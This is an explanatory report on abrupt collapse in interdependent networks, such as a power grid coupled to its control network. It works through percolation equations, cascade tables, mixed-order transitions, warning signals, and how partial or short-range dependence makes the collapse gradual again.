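# Abrupt collapse and hysteresis in interdependent networks

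## How a single network falls apart

Interdependent networks are two or more networks whose nodes depend on each other. The usual example is a power grid and the communication network that controls it. The control computers run on electricity from the grid, and the computers control the power stations. Engineers were the first to recognise the importance of such systems, according to the review *Multilayer network science* (2025), and physicists later modelled them mathematically.

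This report examines two claims about coupled networks. The first is that they fail abruptly. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, calculated that the failure of a small fraction of the nodes in one network can fragment both networks completely. The second is that a coupled system is harder to restart after it collapses than it was to keep running. The first claim can be true without the second. Both describe a departure from the ordinary case of a single network that loses its nodes at random, which has an exact solution.

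### Nodes and two kinds of link

A network is a set of nodes with links between some of them, and the degree of a node is the number of links it has. In a power grid, the nodes might be power stations and the links transmission lines. In the communication network, the nodes are computers and the links data lines. A link that carries power, data or another service within one network is called a connectivity link.

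A power station supplies electricity to the computer that controls it, and each stops working if the other does. This is a dependency link, in which one node cannot work unless another node, usually in a different network, also works.

*The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) explains that failure spreads differently along connectivity links and dependency links. A node that loses a neighbour on a connectivity link keeps working as long as another route connects it to the main body of the network. If it loses its partner on a dependency link, it can fail directly, however many routes it still has. Extra connectivity links therefore make a network harder to break, while extra dependency links make it easier to break. For example, a station with three transmission lines and one control computer may stay in service after losing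 two lines, but it goes out of service if the computer fails, even if all three lines are intact.

Dependency links can also run inside a single network. Parshani and colleagues give the example of a network of companies, where trade creates connectivity links and shared ownership creates dependency links. If one of the owner's companies fails, the owner may be unable to finance the rest, and they fail too.

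### Percolation on a random network

Percolation is the study of whether a network stays connected after some of its nodes or links are removed. It serves as a model of breakdown because any system is assumed to need at least global connectivity to function, an assumption that *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly.

Researchers measure how well connected a network is by its giant component. A component is a set of nodes joined by paths, with no path to any node outside the set. The giant component is the one whose share of all nodes does not shrink to zero as the network grows. Buldyrev and colleagues count every node outside it as failed. This rule is strict, because a detached piece of a real grid may hold both generators and customers and keep supplying power for a while. A network that is still in one piece may also be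 overloaded and useless. Studies disagree on how small the largest piece must become before a real system counts as failed, and Artime and colleagues list thresholds of 1%, 10%, 18% and 80% of the original size. The percolation threshold is best read as the point past which large-scale service is impossible, and a real system may fail well before it.

The simplest network for the calculation is the Erdős–Rényi network, named after the two mathematicians who analysed it around 1960. It has a large number of nodes, and each pair is linked with the same small probability, chosen so that the average node has k links (the mean degree). Individual degrees follow a Poisson distribution, so with k = 4 about 2% of the nodes have no links. Newman (2003), in *The structure and function of complex networks*, calls the model "a good straw man" and says that few people take it seriously as a picture of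 real systems, which have more clustering and far more uneven degrees. He adds that much of the basic intuition about networks still comes from it.

Now remove nodes at random until a share p of them survives. Let P be the share of all the original nodes that are in the giant component. Then

P = p(1 − exp(−kP)).

The two factors are the probabilities of the two conditions a node must meet to belong to the giant component. It must have survived, which has probability p, and it must have at least one link to another node in the giant component. A node has k links on average, and each leads to the giant component with probability P, so the average number of such links is kP. The number of these links follows a Poisson distribution, so it is zero with probability exp(−kP) and at least one with probability 1 − exp(−kP).

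This argument needs care because a node's neighbours are not independent of one another, a problem Gross and Barth (2022) discuss in *Network Robustness Revisited*. If the node is in the giant component, every surviving neighbour must be in it too, because the node connects them to it. Multiplying their probabilities together would therefore be a mistake. The solution is to imagine cutting all the node's links, then ask whether any of its former neighbours is still in the giant component by another route. After the cut the neighbours are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. In an Erdős–Rényi network, a node at the end of a randomly chosen link has, apart from that link, the same distribution of links as any other node, so the same P applies to the node and its neighbours.

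With p = 1, the equation reduces to the classical formula for an undamaged random network. It is also the simplest case (n = 1) of a more general equation for n interdependent networks, in which the bracket is raised to the power n. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) derived this general equation in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*.

### Where the giant component disappears

P = 0 always satisfies the equation. This solution is a by-product of the method, since the rule that a node belongs to the giant component only if a neighbour does also holds when no node belongs. The question is when the equation also has a solution with P above zero.

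Draw both sides of the equation against P. The left side is a straight line with slope 1. The right side is a curve that leaves the origin with slope pk, bends downwards all the way and levels off at p. If pk is 1 or less, the curve lies below the line for every positive P, and zero is the only solution. If pk is greater than 1, the curve starts out above the line, and because it keeps bending it crosses the line exactly once more. That crossing is the size of the giant component. The threshold is therefore pk = 1, or

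p = 1/k.

The result can also be explained simply. Gross and Barth point out that when a share p of the nodes survives a random removal, each survivor keeps on average the same share p of its links. Someone walking through the damaged network therefore finds about pk new links at each node. If pk is greater than one, the walk can continue until it has covered a finite share of the network, but if pk is less than one, it soon runs out of new links.

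For k = 4 the threshold is 0.25, so a random network whose nodes have four links on average can lose up to three quarters of its nodes before the giant component disappears. At p = 0.5 the equation has no simple exact solution, but repeated substitution quickly gives a numerical one. Starting with P = 0.5 on the right side gives 0.432, substituting that gives 0.411, and the values settle at 0.398. About 40% of the original nodes are therefore still in the giant component. Another 50% were removed, and about 10% survived but lost their connection to it.

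The same calculation for other values of p, still with k = 4, gives the whole curve:

| Share of nodes surviving (p) | Share of all nodes in the giant component (P) | Share of the survivors in it (P/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.980 | 98% |
| 0.75 | 0.705 | 94% |
| 0.50 | 0.398 | 80% |
| 0.40 | 0.257 | 64% |
| 0.30 | 0.094 | 31% |
| 0.26 | 0.020 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0% |

The first removals shrink the giant component by little more than the removed nodes themselves. Later removals shrink it more, because each also disconnects other nodes from it. P still falls to zero continuously, with a working state of every size on the way down. For small P, the exponential is close to 1 − kP + (kP)²/2, which gives P ≈ 2(p − 1/k) near the threshold. Each further percentage point of nodes removed then takes about two points off the giant component. An operator who watched only the early decline might well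 be surprised by this steeper one.

Strictly, this describes an infinitely large network. A finite network always has a largest component, and according to Newman, its size at the threshold grows as the two-thirds power of the number of nodes. For a million nodes, that is on the order of ten thousand, or 1%. The sharp corner in the curve at p = 1/k becomes a rounded bend. Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026), in *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks*, note that this rounding makes the critical point hard to predict in practice. They propose using randomly chosen nodes as observers of the connectivity around them. From these observers they derive a quantity they call the susceptibility, and a strong rise in it signals that the transition is near.

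In less artificial networks, the threshold changes a good deal, but the form of the transition under random removal changes less. Gross and Barth's general formula replaces the mean degree k with the mean excess degree, the average number of further links on a node reached by following a link. Hubs, which are nodes with very many links, raise this average. If it is 20, random failure must remove 95% of the nodes to break the giant component. In scale-free networks, where degrees follow a power law and a few hubs hold a large share of the links, the threshold can fall to zero, so that random removal destroys the giant component only by removing every node. Deliberately removing the hubs, however, breaks such a network very quickly. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reports a smooth decline under random removal for both Erdős–Rényi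 and scale-free networks wherever a transition occurs.

Single networks can also fail suddenly. Havlin and colleagues cite several studies that obtained an abrupt transition in one network by changing the rule of percolation. Networks that carry a load can fail suddenly too, because a failed node's traffic moves to its neighbours and can overload them in turn. The gradual decline occurs when nodes fail at random and affect one another only through lost connections.

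### Putting the nodes back

Suppose damage has brought the network with k = 4 down to p = 0.2, below the threshold, and a repair crew then restores nodes at random, together with their links to other working nodes. The giant component begins to form again at p = 0.25. It holds 9.4% of all nodes at p = 0.3 and 39.8% at p = 0.5, the same shares it held at those values of p while the network was being damaged.

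The giant component depends only on which nodes are present, so a network with half its nodes has the same giant component whether it has just lost the other half or just regained this one. The crew need not restore the nodes in reverse order, because any random half gives the same P in a large network. Percolation theory treats growth and removal as a single problem. Havlin and colleagues introduce percolation as the emergence of a giant cluster as nodes are added, then extend it to removal by symmetry.

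Above the threshold, the solution P = 0 is unstable under repeated substitution. At p = 0.5, a starting value as low as 0.01 gives 0.020, then 0.038, then 0.070, and climbs to the same 0.398 as before. So the network cannot stay collapsed while half its nodes are in working order. This assumes that a restored node works as soon as it has a path to the giant component and needs nothing else to start.

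### Jumps, bistability and hysteresis

Randomly removing nodes from a single Erdős–Rényi network shrinks the working share to zero without a jump. Physicists call this a continuous, or second-order, transition.

In a discontinuous, or first-order, transition, the working share of the system drops by a finite amount at one critical value. A substantial part of the system works just above that value, but just below it the system has collapsed.

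Bistability means that a system has two stable states, one working and one collapsed, under the same conditions. The state it settles into depends on where it started.

Hysteresis means that a system collapses and recovers at different values of the same condition, called the collapse threshold and the recovery threshold. Between these thresholds, the system's state depends on its past.

A heavy box on a rough floor is an everyday example of hysteresis. Starting it moving takes a harder push than keeping it moving, so a moderate push will keep a sliding box moving but will not start one at rest. A sudden jump alone does not establish hysteresis, because a system can collapse and recover abruptly at the same value of the control parameter. Showing hysteresis requires following the system both as the parameter rises and as it falls.

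## Why two networks that need each other collapse at once

Buldyrev and colleagues couple two random networks, A and B, each with N nodes and wired independently of the other. Every node in A depends on one randomly chosen node in B, and that node depends on it, so if either fails, the other does too. In the power example, each station is paired with one computer, and neither has a backup. The model appeared as a preprint in 2009 and in *Nature* in 2010, with the 2003 Italian blackout as its motivating example.

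A random failure then leaves only a fraction p of A's nodes intact. The partners of the lost nodes also fail, so B is left with the same fraction. From then on, a node works only while it belongs to the giant component of its own network and its partner works.

Under these rules, only the mutual giant component can survive. This is the largest set of nodes that is connected within each network. Two stations can belong to it only if a route of power lines joins them, a route of data links joins their computers, and both routes run entirely through working pairs. *Multilayer network science* describes the size of this set as a strong indicator of the whole system's resilience.

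A single damaged network breaks into fragments of many sizes, but in the coupled model nearly every node outside the mutual giant component ends up alone. This is because, as Buldyrev and colleagues show, two nodes that are linked in A have only about a k/N chance of also being linked in B. With four links per node and a million nodes, that is four in a million.

### One failure followed through both networks

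In this example, k = 4 in both networks and 40% of the nodes fail, so p = 0.60. The numbers for k = 4 here and below are illustrative calculations from the published equations.

Network A breaks up first. When 60% of the nodes in a single random network remain, its giant component contains 52.7% of the original nodes. Another 7.3% survive the initial failure but stop working because they are cut off from it.

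Their partners in B also stop working, which leaves B with 52.7% of its nodes. Because B is wired independently of A, the missing nodes are a random selection, and the single-network equation applies again with 0.527 in place of p. B's giant component then contains 43.4% of B's original nodes.

The damage now returns to A, which has lost some nodes in the initial failure and others because B broke up. To avoid tracking the two losses separately, Buldyrev and colleagues replace them with one equivalent random failure. B kept 82.4% of the nodes it had when it broke up, and the nodes it lost correspond to a random selection of nodes in A. A's giant component is therefore the same as if a single random failure had left 0.60 × 0.824, or 49.4%, of its nodes, and it contains 39.1% of A's original nodes. Every later stage repeats this calculation, multiplying p by the fraction of nodes the other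 network kept when it last broke up, then finding the giant component of a single network with that many survivors.

The table shows the cascade from p = 0.60 and one from a slightly milder failure, p = 0.62. Each entry is the share of all nodes still working after that stage.

| Stage | Network that breaks up | p = 0.62 | p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.552 | 0.527 |
| 2 | B | 0.466 | 0.434 |
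| 3 | A | 0.430 | 0.391 |
| 4 | B | 0.411 | 0.364 |
| 5 | A | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| 6 | B | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| 7 | A | 0.385 | 0.312 |
| 8 | B | 0.381 | 0.298 |
| 9 | A | 0.378 | 0.283 |
| 10 | B | 0.376 | 0.267 |
| 12 | B | 0.373 | 0.221 |
| 14 | B | 0.371 | 0.114 |
| 15 | A | 0.371 | 0 |
| End | | 0.369 | 0 |

The initial failures differ by two percentage points, and the two systems are still similar after the first stage. With p = 0.62, fewer nodes fail at each stage than at the one before, and the cascade stops with 36.9% of the nodes working. With p = 0.60, the losses also shrink at first, to about 1.4 percentage points at the eighth stage, but then they grow again. At the fifteenth stage, A is equivalent to a single network with 22% of its nodes left, which is below the single-network threshold of 25%, so no giant component remains.

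Neither network would have collapsed alone, because a single network with k = 4 keeps more than half of its original nodes connected after 40% are removed.

### The equation for the pair

The end point of the cascade can be found without following the stages. Let P be the share of all nodes in the mutual giant component. A node belongs to it if it meets three conditions:

- it survived the initial failure, which has probability p;
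- it has at least one link within A to another member;
- its partner has at least one link within B to another member.

The average number of links to members is kP in each network, as it was in the single network, so the second and third conditions each have probability 1 − exp(−kP). The two networks have independent wiring, so the probabilities multiply:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))².

The factor p appears only once because the initial failure removes partners together. The equation is the two-network case of the general formula that Gao and colleagues derived, and it differs from the single-network equation only in the square.

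When the networks have different mean degrees, a and b, the square becomes a product of two different brackets, 1 − exp(−aP) and 1 − exp(−bP). If b is very large, the second bracket is practically 1 and the equation reduces to the single-network one, so a partner network that hardly ever breaks up adds no danger. Havlin and colleagues plot the cases in between and show that both the threshold and the size of the jump shrink as the mean degrees become more unequal.

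### Where the working state disappears

We can again plot both sides of the equation against P. The left side is still a straight line with slope 1, but the right side has a different shape. When P is small, each bracket is about kP, so the right side is about pk²P². Since P² is much smaller than P when P is small, the curve starts out flat at the origin and lies below the line, however many links the nodes have. It then climbs steeply and levels off at p.

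The flat start means that a small working core cannot sustain itself. Suppose that only 1% of the nodes are working and k = 4. A given node has about a 4% chance of a link to one of them, but the chance that the node and its partner both have such a link is only about 0.15%. In a single network above its threshold, by contrast, a small core grows. P = 0 is therefore a stable solution for every p, which matters when operators try to restart a collapsed system.

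If p is high enough, the curve rises above the line and crosses back below it as it levels off, giving two solutions besides zero. At p = 0.62 they are P = 0.267 and P = 0.369. The upper one is the working state, where the cascade in the table stopped. The lower one is unstable and separates starting values that lead to the working state from those that lead to zero.

Reducing p lowers the whole curve, and the two crossings move towards each other until the curve touches the line at a single point, a tangency. If p falls any further, the curve lies below the line for every positive P, so the working solution no longer exists and the cascade continues to P = 0. P jumps to zero because the two crossings meet at a value well above it.

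The tangency also gives the threshold. At that point, the two sides must be equal and must have the same slope:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))² and 1 = 2pk exp(−kP)(1 − exp(−kP)).

Dividing the first equation by the second eliminates p and leaves exp(kP) = 1 + 2kP. Apart from zero, its only solution is kP = 1.2564. Putting this back into the first equation gives the two results of Buldyrev and colleagues:

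p = 2.4554/k at the threshold, and P = 1.2564/k just before collapse.

The abstract of their preprint gives 2.445 for the first constant, but the derivation in the same paper gives 2.4554. With no damage (p = 1), a coupled pair therefore needs an average of at least 2.4554 links per node in each network to have a mutual giant component, whereas a single network needs only one.

For k = 4, the threshold is 0.614, compared with 0.25 for a single network. Random failure of about 39% of the nodes is therefore enough to destroy the pair. At the threshold, P falls from 0.314 to zero. The last column of the next table gives the slope of the curve, which is how many percentage points of working nodes the pair loses for each additional percentage point of initial failure.

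| Share of nodes surviving (p) | P in a single network | P in the coupled pair | Points the pair loses per further point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 1.4 |
| 0.70 | 0.647 | 0.558 | 1.7 |
| 0.65 | 0.588 | 0.460 | 2.3 |
| 0.62 | 0.552 | 0.369 | 4.8 |
| 0.615 | 0.546 | 0.337 | 10 |
| 0.614 (threshold) | 0.544 | 0.314 | no limit |
| 0.60 | 0.527 | 0 | – |

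These results are exact for infinitely large networks. In finite networks, the threshold varies a little because chance makes some initial failures slightly more damaging than others. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs with 128,000 nodes in each network, at a value of p just below the calculated threshold. All the runs followed the theory closely at first, but later some settled with a mutual giant component and the others fragmented completely. The range of p in which both outcomes occur narrows in proportion to 1/√N, so the jump is sharp for large networks.

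### Why hubs stop protecting the system

In a single scale-free network with a degree exponent between 2 and 3, the fraction of nodes that must survive random failure to prevent collapse is zero because of the hubs. Buldyrev and colleagues found that this threshold stays above zero when two such networks are coupled, and that among coupled networks with the same mean degree, those with the broadest degree distributions collapse after the fewest random failures.

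A hub in A depends on a random node in B, which probably has few links. Suppose each link leads to the working core with probability 0.7. A hub with 20 links then loses contact with the core in less than one in ten billion cases. But if its partner has only one link, the partner loses contact in 30% of cases, and the hub fails with it despite having 20 links of its own.

The second reason is that if the mean degree is fixed and some nodes have very many links, more of the others must have only one or two. Losing these nodes does little damage to a single network, but in a coupled pair, each one that fails also makes its partner fail, and that partner may be a hub.

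Giving every node exactly four links, instead of four on average with random variation, has opposite effects on single and coupled networks. It raises the threshold of a single network from 0.25 to 0.333, making it more fragile, but lowers the threshold of a coupled pair from 0.614 to 0.585, making it sturdier. Buldyrev and colleagues also simulated coupled scale-free networks with a mean degree of four and exponents of 3, 2.7 and 2.3, and found that the threshold kept rising as the distribution of links broadened. The argument assumes that partners are paired at random, regardless of how many links each has.

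### A jump with some features of a continuous transition

Many abrupt transitions give no sign of their approach in the quantity that jumps. The coupled pair is different. Its working share bends downwards ever more steeply before it drops, as the last column of the table above shows. Close to the threshold for k = 4, the curve is approximately

P ≈ 0.314 + 0.65√(p − 0.614).

The square root arises because the curve is tangent to the line at the threshold. Near the point of contact, the curve is close to a parabola. Raising p slightly above the threshold lifts the top of this parabola above the line by a small height h, proportional to the increase. The parabola then crosses the line at a distance proportional to √h from its top.

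Power laws of this kind are typical of continuous transitions. A transition that combines them with a jump is called a mixed-order transition, or a hybrid transition by Cho and Kahng (2026) in *Recent Progress on Hybrid Percolation Transitions*. Xue, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* that the square root appears when dependency links reach across the whole system and disappears when they are short.

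Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid spinodals for long-range cascades*, connect the jump to an older idea in physics, the spinodal. Water can remain liquid for a while above its boiling point, even though steam would be more stable, but the spinodal is the limit beyond which the liquid cannot persist. They argue that the collapse threshold of interdependent networks is also a spinodal, beyond which the working state no longer exists. They tested the resulting predictions in simulations of coupled lattices in two to eight dimensions and in models of magnets, contagion and burning electrical fuses.

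#### The plateau

The same critical behaviour determines how the collapse unfolds. At p = 0.60 in the example above, the losses per stage shrank before they grew again. Nearer the threshold, this slow phase becomes a plateau in which the giant component hardly changes for many stages.

Zhou, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks*, explained the plateau by counting how many failures each failure causes at the next stage, a ratio called the branching factor. In their simulations, this ratio starts below one because both networks are still well connected and a loss in one causes a smaller loss in the other. As the networks thin out, the ratio rises to about one and the plateau begins. Each failure now causes one more on average, so the cascade neither grows nor dies away. Eventually the accumulated losses push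 the ratio above one, and the system collapses within a few stages.

The tangency is the same condition in another form. The slope of the curve is the factor by which each round of the calculation multiplies a small extra loss. At the working state for p = 0.62, the slope is 0.87, so extra losses fade. Where the curve touches the line, the slope is exactly one, so they no longer fade.

Much of what happens on the plateau is random. Zhou and colleagues traced each failure to the earlier failure that caused it, which sorted the failures into separate trees. Most trees died out quickly, while a few grew very large. The frequency of trees fell with their size raised to the power −3/2, so a tree one hundred times larger was about a thousand times rarer. The same exponent appears in continuous percolation transitions. With this distribution, a few large trees account for a disproportionate share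 of the losses on the plateau.

The length of the plateau depends on both chance and accumulated damage. Suppose that n nodes fail at each stage. After T stages, random variation has shifted this number by about √(nT), which can bring it to zero once T is about as large as n. The loss of nT nodes over those stages also makes the remaining network slightly more fragile, which adds about n²T²/N to the failures per stage. The two effects are equal when n and T are both on the order of N^(1/3). For a million nodes, that is on the order of a hundred stages with a hundred failures in each, so each stage removes about 0.01% of the system for most of the cascade.

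Buldyrev and colleagues had found, in theory and simulation, that the length of the plateau grows more slowly with network size, as N^(1/4). Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how each group chose p. The earlier calculation used the theoretical threshold for every run, but the true threshold of each simulated pair differs from it by about 1/√N. Most runs were therefore slightly off their own threshold, which shortened their plateaus. Zhou and colleagues instead removed nodes one by one until each pair collapsed, and found N^(1/3).

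#### Small triggers at the threshold

Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, treat the cascade as a population in which each failure's offspring are the failures it causes. They compare it with an epidemic at its critical point, because each failure causes one other on average, just as each case infects one other person. As an epidemic proceeds, fewer people remain to infect, so each case infects fewer others and the transition is continuous. In interdependent networks, every failure leaves the rest more fragile, so each later failure causes more failures and the transition is abrupt.

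The comparison gives a formula for the chance that an initial failure of n₀ nodes makes a system collapse when it is exactly at its threshold. This chance depends only on n₀³/N, where N is the network size. For small initial failures, it is proportional to n₀. If an initial failure of a certain size causes collapse in 72% of cases, one half that size does so in 38% and one twice that size in 99%. The initial failure needed for a given chance of collapse grows as N^(1/3), so a network one thousand times larger needs one only ten times larger, or a hundredth of the share of its nodes. Direct simulations of Erdős–Rényi pairs match the formula well. Dilmoney and colleagues suggest that scale-free networks may be harder to bring down this way because the number of further failures each failure causes varies more, but they have not tested this.

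### What warning an observer would get

An operator who watches only the share of nodes in service gets a late warning. In the example with k = 4, between p = 0.70 and p = 0.65, the pair loses about two percentage points of service for each point of initial failure, much like a single network near the end of its decline. If losses continued at that rate, service would disappear at about p = 0.41. Instead, the pair collapses at p = 0.614, when almost a third of all nodes are still working. Losses accelerate mostly within the last two percentage points before this threshold.

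The duration of small cascades is a better signal. According to Buldyrev and colleagues, the number of stages before a cascade dies out grows as 1/√(p − p_c), where p_c is the threshold. Each time the distance to the threshold shrinks to a quarter, disturbances take about twice as long to settle. An operator who recorded how long ordinary faults last could in principle see this slowing while the system still works. Locating the threshold precisely is harder, because random differences between networks hide the critical fluctuations. In the simulations of Bonamassa and colleagues, the critical behaviour is confined to a range of p that shrinks as N^(−2/3), while the threshold itself varies between networks by about N^(−1/2). For a million nodes, that variation is ten times the width of the critical range.

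Once a plateau has begun, the total in service barely changes, but failures continue at a low, steady rate, each causing about one more. In *Universal mechanism for hybrid percolation transitions*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2017) found the same sequence of long critical branching and sudden collapse in several other models. They call the first phase a "golden time" for intervening. Its length depends on how long each stage takes, so a hundred stages could last minutes or days.

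Researchers differ sharply on how useful long cascades are as a warning. Bar-Ilan University's *The Physics of the Unexpected*, an announcement of laboratory work on superconducting networks, presents them as early warning signs of full collapse. In Complexity Science Hub's *When Systems Suddenly Tip* (2025), which reports a study by Thurner, Korbel and Havlin, Korbel says that no reliable indicator shows when the collapse will come, even after a system has passed its tipping point. That study used simulations of magnetic models and no data from real infrastructure.

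The model supports a limited version of both statements. A branching factor near one is evidence that the system is close to its threshold, but it does not show whether the present cascade will die out or when the final fall will begin. Zhou and colleagues found that, at the threshold, the standard deviation of the cascade's duration grows with system size at the same rate as the average duration. Relative to that average, the duration is therefore as unpredictable in a large network as in a small one. An operator who detects a plateau has reason to act at once, but may have less than the average time to do so.

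## When the collapse becomes gradual again

The coupled pair collapses in one jump because a small working core cannot sustain itself. This result assumes that every node depends on a partner, that the partner may be anywhere in the other network, that the two networks have unrelated wiring, and that every node outside the mutual giant component stops working. Real systems depart from all of these assumptions to some degree. Some departures make the collapse gradual again, while others only shrink the jump or move the threshold.

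### When only some nodes depend on a partner

Some power stations can run without outside instructions, and some control computers have their own electricity supply. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) therefore let only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on the other network. The transition was abrupt when this fraction was large and continuous when it was small. Failures still passed back and forth between the networks in the continuous case, so a cascade alone is not evidence of an abrupt transition.

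The symmetrical case shows why. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, give each node a probability q of depending on a random partner, and random failure leaves a share p of each network. For two Erdős–Rényi networks with mean degree k, their equations combine into

P = p(1 − exp(−kP)) × (1 − q + qp(1 − exp(−kP))).

The part before the multiplication sign is the single-network formula. The part after it is the probability that the node either has no partner or has one that survived and is connected.

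When P is small, dependent nodes contribute almost nothing, because their partners are rarely in the core. Independent nodes need only their own link to the core, so they give the right side of the equation a slope of pk(1 − q) at the origin. For a fully dependent pair, this slope is zero. A small core can grow if the slope exceeds 1.

That alone does not rule out a jump. As the core grows, more dependent nodes have working partners, which bends the curve upwards. More nodes also have several links to the core when one is enough, which bends it downwards. If the upward bend is stronger, the curve touches the line well above zero and the working share jumps. The two effects balance when 2q = k(1 − q)². For k = 4, this gives a critical share of dependent nodes of 0.5. Denser networks can have a larger share before the collapse becomes abrupt (0.64 for k = 10), and sparser ones a smaller share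 (0.38 for k = 2).

The next table is an illustrative calculation from the equation, with k = 4.

| Share of dependent nodes (q) | Collapse threshold (p) | Working share just before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.588 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.708 | 0.23 |
| 1.00 | 0.784 | 0.31 |

The last threshold is 0.784 rather than the earlier 0.614 because random failure here removes nodes from each network separately. A pair stays intact only if both members survive, which has probability 0.784 × 0.784, or about 0.614. With a fifth of the nodes made independent, 23% of the system still fails abruptly.

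The critical share also depends on how the dependence is split between the two networks. Parshani and colleagues calculate that if every node in B depends on A, the jump disappears only when fewer than 20.8% of A's nodes depend on B. This threshold does not change with the mean degree, provided that the mean degree is the same in both networks and they are not too sparse. If both average fewer than 1.5 links per node, no combination of shares produces a jump.

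Scale-free networks can combine abrupt and gradual collapse, whereas two Erdős–Rényi networks show only one or the other. *Percolation of Partially Interdependent Scale-free Networks* (2012) describes cases in which the giant component drops sharply to a smaller size and then shrinks smoothly to zero.

### An exact solution with three links per node

Goltsev and Dorogovtsev solve a related case exactly. They take a single random network in which every node has three connectivity links and, with probability r, also a dependency link to another random node. Let Z be the probability that a connectivity link leads to the giant component. Apart from the collapsed solution Z = 0, small values of Z must satisfy

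(1 − 2p(1 − r)) + p(1 − r)(1 − 6pr)Z + (a positive term in Z²) = 0.

The continuous transition occurs where the expression in the first bracket is zero, at p = 1/(2(1 − r)). The factor of 2 appears because a node reached by following a link has two further links. The factor 1 − r is the fraction of nodes without a dependency link. Only these nodes count, because a dependent node's partner is almost never in a very small component.

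Just above this threshold, the first bracket is slightly negative, so the remaining terms must balance it. If 6pr is less than 1, the middle term is positive and a small Z is enough, so the giant component shrinks to zero without a jump. If 6pr is greater than 1, the middle term is also negative and only a larger Z can balance the two, so the component has a minimum size below which it collapses. At the threshold, 6pr equals 3r/(1 − r), which reaches 1 at r = 1/4. The transition is therefore continuous when fewer than a quarter of the nodes have a dependency link and mixed-order when more do. The boundary, at r = 1/4 and p = 2/3, is a tricritical point, where a line of continuous transitions becomes a line of jumps.

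A continuous collapse can still be very steep. Near the threshold, the working share falls by 6(1 − r)²/(1 − 4r) percentage points for each further point of random failure. This rate is 6 points with no dependency links, 19 at r = 0.2 and 87 at r = 0.24. At the tricritical point, the equations give a working share of 24% when p is one percentage point above the threshold, so the last point of damage removes almost a quarter of the network even though the decline is continuous. At r = 0.5, the network collapses abruptly at p = 0.839, with 51% of its nodes still working.

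The type of transition also affects the susceptibility, which Goltsev and Dorogovtsev derive from their observers as a warning signal. It is the number of nodes each additional observer brings within reach, and it equals the average size of the small clusters that form as the network breaks up. Before a continuous collapse, it grows in inverse proportion to the distance from the threshold, so halving the distance doubles it. Before a mixed-order collapse, which is more sudden, it grows only with the inverse square root of the distance, so halving the distance raises it by about 41% and the warning is weaker.

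In a continuous transition, the susceptibility rises in the same way whether the network approaches the threshold from the working side or the collapsed side. In a mixed-order transition, it stays finite on the collapsed side, so someone rebuilding the network would see no comparable surge before the threshold. These are theoretical results for very large random networks, and Goltsev and Dorogovtsev did not test them on data from a real system.

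### How far dependency links reach

Power grids and cable networks mostly connect neighbouring places, and a power station may well depend on a nearby computer. In *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012) model this with two stacked square lattices. Each node has connectivity links to its four nearest neighbours and depends on one random node in the other lattice, at most r steps away along each axis.

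At r = 0, every node depends on the node directly above or below it. The two lattices are identical, so the second loses the same nodes as the first and causes no further failures in it. The pair therefore behaves like a single lattice, with a continuous transition at p = 0.593. As r increases, the threshold rises roughly linearly, to 0.738 at about eight lattice units, and the transition stays continuous. Beyond that, the collapse is abrupt, and the threshold gradually falls to 0.683 when partners can be anywhere. In that limit, the giant component drops from 60% of the nodes to zero.

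A pair of interdependent lattices is most fragile when the dependency links have an intermediate length. Li and colleagues explain this by following the edge of a hole in the lattices. Right at the edge, about half of the nodes lose their partners because those partners were inside the hole. The losses fall to zero at a distance of r, the maximum length of a dependency link. If the strip thinned by these losses is wide enough, it breaks apart, the hole grows, and nodes along the new edge lose their partners in turn. Longer dependency links make the strip wider, so the hole can spread through a less damaged system. When r is about 38, a long straight edge advances even through lattices with no other damage.

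Random failure must first open a hole about as large as the link length r. With short links, such holes are common. Many begin to grow as soon as growth is possible, and each can stop at any point, so the loss is gradual. Holes of the necessary size are still just common enough when links are about eight units long, but they are rare when links are longer. The system then survives until more damage opens one, and by that point conditions allow the hole to spread without stopping and destroy the whole system. The longer the links, the rarer the necessary hole and the more damage the system withstands first. Larger systems have more places where such a hole can form, so their threshold is somewhat higher.

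The same mechanism makes the location of damage important. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) describes a metastable regime in which the system survives scattered random failures, but a single hole larger than a critical radius spreads and destroys it. This radius depends on p and r but not on system size, so in a large system the hole can start as a vanishingly small share of the nodes. At intermediate range, the giant component also doesn't show the square-root decline that precedes a mixed-order collapse, so one possible warning is missing. Gross and colleagues expect the same regime in superconducting networks coupled by heat, but nobody had explored it experimentally when they wrote.

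### Does coupling always sharpen the transition?

Before Li and colleagues published their result, *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (Son, Grassberger and Paczuski, 2011) disputed the general claim that interdependence makes collapse more abrupt. Son and colleagues simulated coupled networks with a faster algorithm, which adds nodes one at a time, and confirmed the jump at 2.4554 links per node for Erdős–Rényi networks.

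Son and colleagues coupled two lattices by putting each node directly above its partner, and deleted connectivity links at random from each lattice so that the two had gaps in different places. The mutual giant component then disappeared continuously. Near the threshold p_c, its size followed a power law, (p − p_c)^β, where a smaller exponent β means a steeper final drop and β = 0 means a jump. They measured β = 0.172 in two dimensions, compared with 0.139 for a single lattice, and 0.51 in three dimensions, compared with 0.417. Coupling therefore made the transition less sharp, but the system was still fragile. When each lattice kept 60% of its links, randomly removing about 4% of the nodes was enough to destroy the mutual giant component.

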